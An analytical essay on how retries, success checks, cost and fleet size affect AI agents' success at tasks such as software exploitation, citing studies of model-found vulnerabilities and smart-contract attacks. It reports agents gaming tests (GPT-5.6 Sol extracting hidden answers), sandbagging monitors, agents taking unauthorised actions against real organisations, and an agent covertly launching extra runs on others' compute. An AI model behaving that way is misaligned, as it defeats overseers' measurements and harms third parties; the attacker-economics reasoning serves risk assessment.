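Better knowledge of a task narrows the spread. The method in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts the model's success rate on each question, then puts a Beta distribution around that prediction to allow for differences it misses. An expert on a particular computer system could in principle do the same for an attack on it. The simple formula is appropriate only once somebody has a good estimate of p for the one task that matters.

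### What makes attempts more varied

Varying the attempts helps if it removes the shared cause of failure. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, made repeated attempts at biological attacks that failed for a shared reason, and further attempts of the same kind would not have helped. For an AI agent, somebody could change the model, the wording of the instructions, the route to the goal or the agent's information about earlier failures.

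Adding a second model could substantially raise the share of tasks completed. Suppose another model, like GPT-5, fails every time on a third of METR's tasks. If its failures are unrelated to GPT-5's, both models fail on only one task in nine, and together they can complete 89% of the tasks instead of 67%. If it fails on the same third, it adds nothing. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, since some tasks are hard for every model.

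Meir and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that attempts by the same system tend to fail together. They gave two Llama models 1,319 school-level mathematics problems, with a total budget of five attempts per problem and retries only for unsolved ones. The larger model solved 93.2% on the first attempt and the smaller one 81.3%, but after retries the smaller model had solved 99.0% and the larger one 97.5%. The smaller model must therefore have solved at least 20 or so problems that the larger one did not. Some of these problems may have wrong answers in the answer key, which a less accurate model is more likely to match by accident.

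A newer model can also make an apparently impossible task feasible, as the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did with the Cooling Tower simulation. An attacker who fails with this year's model can try the same target again with next year's.

The evidence on varying instructions and routes is weaker. Brown and colleagues varied attempts only through the randomness in the model's choice of words. Randomness alone can sometimes change the route, as it did in the two Qwen3-32B runs. They suggested varying the instructions between attempts, letting models see the results of running their code, and showing them previous attempts, but tested none of these. The measured exponents therefore describe an agent repeating one set-up, and may understate what a person who keeps changing the set-up could achieve.

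Telling models about their earlier failures has so far helped less than one might expect. Meir and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment, this time showing the models their previous answer and telling them it was wrong. With two attempts allowed per problem, the larger model solved 97.5% of problems with this feedback and 97.0% without it, but the smaller model solved only 94.2% with feedback and 98.2% without it.

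This was a limited test, since the problems were easy and the feedback did not explain the mistake. An agent trying to break into a computer or repair a program may get an error message that points to the cause, which is much more useful than learning only that an answer was wrong.

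## How an agent can tell that an attempt worked

A success signal is any observation from which an agent, or whoever runs it, can learn whether an attempt worked. An error message that points to the cause of a failure is one example. The retry formula gives the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds, but it leaves out whether anyone can identify the success. A person with a thousand programs, one of which works, has gained little unless they can find the one that does.

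Some harms can happen without any signal that an attempt worked. If one of an agent's attempts deletes a company's live database, the data are gone whether or not anyone on the attacker's side notices. Signals matter when someone must choose which attempt's output to use, such as a program or a forged document, and when one step of a task has to work before the next can start.

### Where signals come from

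The best signals of success are immediate and hard to misread, such as a program crashing, a password opening an account, or money appearing in a bank balance. An agent can detect these itself, so it can make hundreds of attempts overnight with nobody watching.

An agent can also test an attempt on a copy of the target. A programmer runs new code against a set of tests before giving it to customers, and a burglar can practise on a lock of the same make without the owner of the real lock hearing about the failures. But a success on the copy is less informative the more the copy differs from the target.

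Signals can also come late or never. Someone who sends a forged letter and hears nothing doesn't know whether the recipient saw through it or hasn't opened it. Someone who spreads a false rumour before an election will probably never learn whether it changed any votes. If each result takes a month to arrive and each attempt depends on the previous result, a person gets about twelve attempts a year, however quickly an agent produces new ideas.

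In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a post from January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan gives two requirements for turning more computing into more successes. The agent must be able to search its environment and verify its results without human help, and the verification must be fast and accurate. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a flaw in a small program and asked for working attacks under six sets of conditions, with software checking each result. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six and Opus 4.5 under four. As the tasks became harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, until his budget ran out. He cautions that the program was at least ten times simpler than its counterparts in Chrome and Firefox.

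### How many of the flagged attempts are real

Most checkers make mistakes, and when successes are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the attempts a checker passes are failures. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, and that a checker passes every success but also wrongly passes 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes the 10 successes and about 50 of the 990 failures, so only about one in six of the attempts it passes is a success.

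In general, if p is the per-attempt success rate, s is the share of successes that the checker passes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then:

share of flagged attempts that are real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table assumes that the checker never misses a success (s = 1).

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | Checker passes 5% of failures | Checker passes 1% of failures | Checker passes 0.1% of failures |
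|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

When a checker wrongly passes failed attempts at the same rate as the agent succeeds, about half the attempts it flags as successes are real. The rarer the success, the more accurate the checker has to be. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and the checker wrongly passes 5% of failures, a thousand attempts produce 10 successes and about 50 false alarms. Making more attempts doesn't raise the share of flagged attempts that are real, because ten thousand attempts produce 100 successes and about 495 false alarms. A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another 5% checker would cut the 50 or so false alarms to two or three, and about four in five of the remaining attempts would be real successes. But a model asked to check its own work twice may well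 make the same mistake both times.

The damage from a false alarm depends on what happens when someone acts on it. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who uses his agent's attempts without checking them needs 299 for a 95% chance that at least one works. If he uses only the attempts that the 5% checker passes, he needs about 17. The agent still makes nearly 300 attempts in private, but the target sees only 17. So even though five out of six attempts the checker passes are failures, it can be very useful to someone who can tolerate a few failures, but not to someone who gets only one chance.

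### Checking one step at a time

A signal at every step helps much more than a signal at the end. The agent described earlier, which gets each of twenty steps right 90% of the time, completes only 12% of its runs. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³). It then completes 98% of its runs (0.999^20 = 0.98).

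The extra work is small. Each step takes 1.11 tries on average (1 + 0.1 + 0.01), so the whole task takes about 22 tries. An agent that can check only the final result has to run the task about eight times on average to succeed, or about 164 steps.

The gain depends heavily on the quality of the check. The next table assumes a check that never rejects a correct step but misses some incorrect ones. When it misses one, the agent carries on with the error.

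| Share of failed steps that the check catches | Chance of completing all twenty steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 34% |
| None | 12% |

The agent also has to be able to undo a failed step, which is possible with a line of code but not with a sent email. Correlated failures can also cancel the gain from retrying. If every failed step fails because the agent lacks some knowledge, the chance of completing the task stays at 12%.

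Compounding errors are much less of an obstacle when a task gives the agent a clear result at each stage, as programming often does.

### Searching for software flaws

The clearest evidence about success signals comes from searches for software security flaws, where researchers have counted hits and false alarms. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes a test that used a flaw he had found himself in the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. In each of 100 runs, he gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and asked it to look for flaws of that type.

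By Heelan's count, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, concluded in 66 that there was no bug, and raised a false alarm in 28. (The counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. At o3's rate of 8%, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. But only 8 of o3's 36 bug reports were correct, and Heelan could pick them out because he already knew what the flaw was.

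Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the original flaw in only 1 run out of 100. But another report described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, and it was real. He estimated that there was about 1 useful report for every 50 useless ones.

When Heelan read about the new flaw, he realised that his own proposed fix for the old one was inadequate. He went back to the earlier reports and found that some had already described the problem. So many of the reports were wrong that he doubted he would have read them all carefully enough to notice. When a sceptical reader objected that language models don't understand code, he replied that it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense, as long as there is some way to verify solutions.

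In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concentrated on flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because existing software can detect these automatically and almost without error. The agent runs a program and tries to make it misbehave, and the detection software shows whether it succeeded. The team spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, and had not yet seen a false alarm. They also sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

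The team also made about 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total. These produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

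An agent can have a near-perfect check on its attempts and still fail. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found many flaws but had failed to turn any of them into a working attack from another computer, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layers of defence. It did produce nearly a dozen attacks that start from an ordinary user's account on the machine itself. The researchers also say they have no near-perfect check for logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, because the program does nothing that detection software would recognise as forbidden.

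A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that the flaw matters for security. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes an AI model's report on curl, the data-transfer program he maintains. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws, but only the model had confirmed them. After several hours of work, Stenberg's team concluded that one was a security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. In a later batch of 45 findings, the team accepted five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Following the advice in one of the remaining four would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

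Larger counts also show that a model can be right that a flaw exists but wrong about how serious it is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in important software, covers 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and that people then reviewed. Of these, 90.6% were real, but 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Severity depends on how people install and use a program, as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains, and an agent can't easily learn that from the source code.

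By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, as Help Net Security noted of similar figures in May. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers decided not to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

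Garrity, whose company sells information about software flaws, doubted an earlier version of the rate (91.4%) because Anthropic's public record contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the withdrawn findings may have been real. Anthropic withdraws an entry when somebody already knew about the flaw or when an edit to the details requires a new entry.

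Defenders have much more checking to do than attackers. They have to confirm each flaw, report it and wait for a repair. By November, maintainers had repaired only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can often test it on their own copy of the software.

### Profit as a signal

A gain in money is an even simpler signal of success than a crash. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers share) that holds and moves money automatically. In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents on smart contracts in a simulated copy of a blockchain. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent's balance rose by at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own currency. The minimum kept agents from passing with tiny, harmless trades.

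In a test on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. Running the GPT-5 agent cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw.

Agents succeeded on only about one contract in 1,400. A checker that wrongly passed 5% of failures would have mixed the two real flaws with about 142 false alarms, and sorting through them could easily have cost more than the entire $218 profit. Using the balance as the signal made that sorting unnecessary. The copy was also realistic. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently exploited that flaw to take about $1,000.

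The code and balances of these contracts are public, so a simulation can reproduce them almost exactly. Few other targets are so easy to copy. In the Firefox test that Help Net Security describes, Claude Mythos Preview turned known crashes into working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 managed 2. But the test browser lacked some of the protections that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

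### When the test is slow, dangerous or the attack itself

An attacker who can develop a method on his own computer can make mistakes without the victim noticing. But according to Heelan, several parts of a break-in don't allow this, including getting into the network, moving between its machines, staying there and removing data. The agent has to do some of its searching inside the victim's network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan considers his own experiments much less informative about these tasks.

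Heelan compares operating inside a hostile network to the work of the engineers who keep a company's systems running. An agent that deletes the production database while looking for a solution can't go back and try another. If companies begin to sell general-purpose AI agents that do these engineers' whole job, he would take it as a sign that agents can also operate inside a hostile network. In January 2026, he knew of no company selling such agents.

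Feedback on physical work is often slow. Suppose a laboratory can test ten samples a week and 1% of the samples work. It needs 299 tests, or about 30 weeks, for a 95% chance of at least one success. An AI system can shorten the wait by predicting which samples will fail, but not by suggesting thousands of new ones a day. If its predictions are as good as the 5% checker's, the laboratory needs to test only about 17 samples, which takes less than two weeks. Better selection may therefore be the most useful thing an AI system could offer a slow laboratory.

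A dangerous test that fails can also injure the people doing the work or attract the police. Test results help only those who act on them, and Aum Shinrikyo sometimes ignored its own.

Tests of AI agents probably overstate their ability in areas where it is hard to tell whether an attempt worked. METR points out that developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade, and that they do so extensively. Agents are therefore likely to be best at the kind of task that fills benchmarks. METR's researchers found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks, though they attribute this to weaknesses such as poor perception rather than to a lack of feedback on whether an attempt worked.

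### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Agents sometimes satisfy the checker instead of completing the task. METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests.

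Because of the cheating, METR could not say how capable the model was. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

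METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding them removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

If an agent completes a task honestly in 1% of attempts and passes the checker by cheating in another 10%, only one in eleven passing attempts is a real success, and running the same checker again won't remove the fakes. Cheating therefore makes an agent less useful to attackers as well as employers. The problem is greatest for tasks where a set of tests gives the only sign of success, because other signs, such as money in an account the attacker controls, are much harder to fake.

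An agent can also attack the checker, so the defender's dilemma applies to the checker too. Reading hidden files to pass a test, for example, would count as a security breach outside the test.

People can use another model to look for cheating, but they need to check its results. In November 2025, METR ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating, and human reviewers agreed about 14. It wrongly flagged only 13 of the other 371 attempts (3.5%), but cheating was about as rare, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. Marking the 14 attempts as failures cut GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

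METR also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberately performing worse than one can. A GPT-5 monitor flagged seven of 51 runs, but people read the seven and found that all were false alarms.

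## How cost limits the number of attempts

Even an agent that recognises every success has to get through its failures first, and somebody pays for each one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, the average number needed for a first success, N, follows from a short argument. The agent always makes one attempt. With chance 1 − p it fails and is back where it started, with another N attempts to expect. So N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1/p. If each attempt costs C, then:

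expected spending to the first success = C / p

At $5 an attempt and a 1% success rate, the first success costs $500 on average. But a $500 budget, which covers 100 attempts, produces no success 37% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success costs about 3C/p, where C is the cost per attempt and p is the success rate, or $1,500 in this case.

### Ord's half-life

Both C and p depend on the length of the task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for p. He suggested that agents have a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. An agent's success rate then halves with each fixed length of task, much as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life:

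p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's half-life. Ord measures both in the time a skilled person would need, so the half-life equals the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate.

Long tasks would behave this way if they consisted of many steps in a row, each with the same chance of ruining the attempt. Ord's curve, which has one adjustable number, matched METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. It predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord called the evidence only suggestive. He also found that people did better on long tasks than his rule predicts. They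 succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which under his rule implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

Because the expected number of attempts is 1/p, it doubles with every half-life. A task of ten half-lives needs 1,024 attempts on average, and one of twenty needs 1,048,576. Each attempt also gets longer. If c is the cost per unit of task length, one attempt costs c × t, and:

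expected spending = c · t · 2^(t/h)

Going from ten half-lives to twenty therefore multiplies the cost by 2,048. Cheaper computing offsets little of this increase. At ten half-lives, halving c lets the same budget cover a task that is longer by slightly less than one half-life.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. If the agent notices each failure at once and stops, the expected spending drops to c × (h / ln 2) × (2^(t/h) − 1). For a task ten half-lives long, that is about a seventh as much, but it still doubles with each additional half-life. Only an agent that can check and save its progress as it works avoids this doubling.

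### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive, to METR's data. It adds a shape parameter, κ (kappa):

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is Ord's rule. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no better.

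In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord reversed his earlier view and wrote that agents probably don't have a half-life. He was persuaded more by κ being below 1 for every model than by the closer fit, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

The costs differ greatly. The table assumes an agent that has a 50% time horizon of two hours and costs $10 for each hour the task would take a human.

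| Task length | Cost of one attempt | Expected attempts, constant hazard | Expected spending | Expected attempts, κ = 0.6 | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $20 | 2 | $40 | 2 | $40 |
| 10 hours | $100 | 32 | $3,200 | 6 | $620 |
| 20 hours | $200 | 1,024 | $205,000 | 16 | $3,200 |
| 40 hours | $400 | about 1 million | $419 million | 65 | $26,000 |

At κ = 0.9, the other end of Hamilton's range, the 40-hour task would take about 29,000 attempts. METR's data hardly constrain these figures, because they include few long tasks and agents rarely succeed at those. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's own curve, which falls even more slowly on very long tasks. Each curve fitted better for seven models.

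A deeper problem is that κ fitted to such a curve can suggest a declining hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. This can happen if the hazard rate is high for some tasks and low for others. Most successes on long tasks then come from the low-hazard ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than Ord's rule predicts. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in a preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that METR's type of curve can't rule it out. When Zhao simulated agents whose hazard rate was constant within each task, the fitted κ was 0.53.

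Running the same tasks twice can help separate the two explanations. An agent with a 50% success rate would succeed both times on 25% of tasks if tasks of the same length were all equally hard, but on 50% if it always solved half of them and never solved the rest. The share of tasks solved both times therefore indicates how much tasks differ in difficulty, and Zhao used it to estimate how the hazard changes within a task.

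In METR's records of tens of thousands of runs, Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly fell. It seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older of two datasets and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. When Zhao kept only the newer dataset's tasks that people had been timed on, the rise no longer appeared for any of those ten. The method assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao accepts that the apparent rise may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

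If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the table's average of 16 attempts for a 20-hour task is right only for someone who tries a different task each time. Someone who wants to complete one particular task may need far more.

### What an attempt costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per attempt. The formula's fixed c is therefore too optimistic for long tasks. Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had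 estimated their prices from those of an older model.

Attempts at breaking into computers seem to cost a similar amount. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that, by AISI's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at the institute's 32-step simulated attack cost about $80 and took about 10 hours. Claude Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so an attempt of the same size would cost about $400. A completed attack would then cost about $1,300 on average at the model's 30% success rate in April 2026, and about $670 at the later checkpoint's 60%. AISI thinks agents would probably do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed per attempt, so spending more on each attempt may sometimes be better than paying for more attempts.

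The best-documented prices come from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 open problems, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by Astra's 3% success rate to get roughly $10,000 per solution.

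| Task | Cost of one attempt | Successes | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a new flaw in a smart contract (GPT-5) | $1.22 | 2 in 2,849 | $1,738 |
| Simulated network attack (Claude Mythos Preview, April) | about $400 | 3 in 10 | about $1,300 |
| Solving any of 68 open problems (GPT-6 Astra) | up to $300 | 2 in 68 | about $10,000 |
| Solving Erdős problem 74 (GPT-6 Astra) | $159 on average | 6 in 6 | $159 |

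The last two rows differ so much because $10,000 is the cost of solving some problem on the list, rather than a specific one. All six of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts at Problem 74 succeeded, for between $47 and $271. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for more than $220,000, or an average of about $44,000 each, so the three beyond the original two cost much more.

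A pricing mistake also provided a small test of larger budgets. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts meant to stop at $300 cost $545 to $572, and one attempt solved a third problem for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score. With it included, Astra solved three problems for about $37,000, or $12,000 each. Nearly doubling the budget per attempt therefore left the cost per solution about the same, though three solutions are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

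### Falling prices and longer half-lives

Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how fast the price of a given capability can fall. At its limit of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 per hour of human work, or about $525 an attempt. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about four months later, handled two-hour tasks for about $240. The hourly price therefore fell by about two thirds, for slightly longer tasks at the same 50% success rate. Both figures rest on the prices that Ord doubted, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

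The newest models are often more expensive. Ord found that hourly costs tended to rise with time horizons, and he suspected that heavier spending partly explained METR's trend.

A longer half-life can reduce the cost of a hard task much more than a lower price can. In METR's early figures, time horizons doubled every seven months. Under Ord's rule, one doubling turns a task of ten half-lives into one of five and cuts the expected number of attempts from 1,024 to 32. With κ = 0.6, it cuts the number from 16 to 6. In either case, an attacker who can't afford a target this year may do better to wait than to keep trying. Hard tasks can become feasible quickly. The Erdős problems were all unsolved in August 2026, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

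### Who pays

A funded attacker can make as many attempts as the budget covers. At $400 per attempt, $10,000 buys 25 attempts, which give a 22% chance of at least one success if each has a 1% chance. A million dollars buys 2,500 attempts, which make at least one success almost certain if each has a 1% chance and 92% likely if each has a 0.1% chance.

An attacker who wants money will stop much earlier if the prize is small. An attempt is worth making only if p × V is greater than C, where V is the value of a success. A $400 attempt at a $1 million prize therefore needs a success rate above 1 in 2,500. An attacker who wants to destroy something doesn't need to recover the cost, so only the budget limits the number of attempts.

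The software developer Simon Willison (2026) passes on Drew Breunig's argument that this makes security a spending contest, in which defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The argument probably overstates the defenders' burden, because a flaw they repair stays repaired for every later attacker, while attackers who work separately each have to pay for their own search. But it is stronger where repairs are slow, as they have been for the flaws that Anthropic's models found.

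An agent that uses someone else's computers pays nothing for a failed attempt, so the owner's budget and attention limit how many attempts it can make. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI paid for every run and chose how many to start, which limited the agents' opportunities. An agent that can start extra runs unnoticed could get many more. If a company spends $100,000 a day on AI and nobody would notice another 1%, an agent could make about 900 extra attempts a year at $400 each.

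An agent that has to earn its keep has the tightest limit. Suppose clients pay w per hour of human work for each success and nothing for a failure. Under Ord's rule, the agent earns w × t × 2^(−t/h) per attempt on average and spends c × t, so it breaks even when:

t = h × log₂(w/c)

If the engineer's rate is $120 an hour and the agent costs $10 an hour, the longest task that pays is 3.6 half-lives, or about 7 hours for the agent in the table. With κ = 0.6, it is 8.4 half-lives, or about 17 hours. If someone paid the engineer's rate also has to spend six minutes checking each hour's worth of work, c rises to $22 and the limit under Ord's rule drops to 2.4 half-lives.

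Such an agent could also run out of money through bad luck. At the limit of 3.6 half-lives, it succeeds on average once in twelve attempts, so even with enough savings for 20 attempts, it has an 18% chance of running out before its first payment.

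## Many agents running at once

A fleet is a group of agents that run at the same time, often as copies of one model. The formula for the cost of a first success doesn't apply when a fleet does ordinary work, because the formula counts every failed attempt as money lost. For example, a company's agents might answer customers, fix software and file invoices. Nobody is trying to make them delete a database, and the useful work pays for each run. But if each run also has a small chance of a harmful act, thousands of runs create thousands of chances for harm at no extra cost.

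The retry formula still applies, with k as the number of runs and p as the chance that a run includes the harmful act. If 30,000 agents are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing the act, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

| Chance of the harmful act per run | 1,000 runs | 30,000 runs | 1 million runs |
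|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.0% |

If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, a company that tests 1,000 runs before release has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It will then probably have an incident the first time it runs 30,000 agents.

Runs also build up over time. If 30,000 agents each complete one task a day, they make 3 million runs in 100 days. An act with a 1 in a million chance per run would then be 95% likely to happen at least once. Keeping that likelihood below 1% over the 100 days would require a rate below about 1 in 300 million runs. To demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, the company would need about 900 million runs without an incident.

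### Parallel and sequential attempts

A deliberate attacker can run agents one after another or all at once. If the attempts are independent, pass@k is the same either way, but the time, cost and number of successes differ. The table assumes nine attempts with a 30% success rate, each taking 10 hours and costing $400, which is roughly what AISI's simulated network attack involved.

| | One after another, stopping at the first success | All at once |
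|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 96% | 96% |
| Average number of attempts | 3.2 | 9 |
| Average cost | about $1,300 | $3,600 |
| Time | 32 hours on average, 90 at most | 10 hours |
| Average number of successes | 0.96 | 2.7 |

If the defenders close the route 48 hours after the attack starts, the sequential attacker has had time for four complete attempts, which give a 76% chance of success, while the parallel attacker finished long before. Parallel attempts lose this advantage if the defenders react within a few hours, and nine simultaneous break-ins may be easier to notice than one.

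Agents running in parallel can also cause accidents in parallel. If each of 30,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a harmful act, there is an 80% chance of at least two such acts. If the agents ran one at a time, the company could stop after the first.

When attempts run one after another, each can build on the last. Agents that start together all lack the same information, so a hundred of them can make the same mistake within the same hour. If they can communicate, though, each can use what the others discover while all of them are still running.

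### Copies of one model

Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they tend to react alike to the same situation. If a faulty task leads one copy to break a rule, it will probably lead others to break it too.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 30,000 agents. In one, each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a harmful act every day. In the other, a fault such as a bad software update affects the whole fleet on one day in 100, and on that day 1 agent in 100 commits a harmful act. Both fleets average three harmful acts a day.

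| | Independent agents | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one harmful act on a given day | 95% | 1% |
| Harmful acts on a day that has any | about 3 | about 300 |
| Chance of 100 days without any | practically zero | 37% |

As with correlated failures, the shared cause makes a single ruinous act less likely on any given day but leaves the average damage the same. But some harms need many agents to act together, such as overwhelming a security team that can handle 20 incidents a day. Only the second fleet is likely to cause those. Its safety record is also less informative, because the fleet has more than a one in three chance of going 100 days without an incident.

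### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Since no developer can test as many runs as a large fleet will make, it helps to be able to estimate rates too low to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposed a method for single questions put to a model. They start from a question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will show a particular bad behaviour. For n questions with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

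aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the retry formula with a different p for each attempt. Much of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so the method predicts how high those probabilities will be among many more questions than the developer has tested.

The researchers convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to higher scores. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p for the riskiest question by the same factor.

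Suppose that p, the chance of a bad answer, is 1 in a million for the riskiest of 100 questions and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches 6.1 for the riskiest of 10,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 460. For the riskiest of 100,000, the chance is about 1 in 60.

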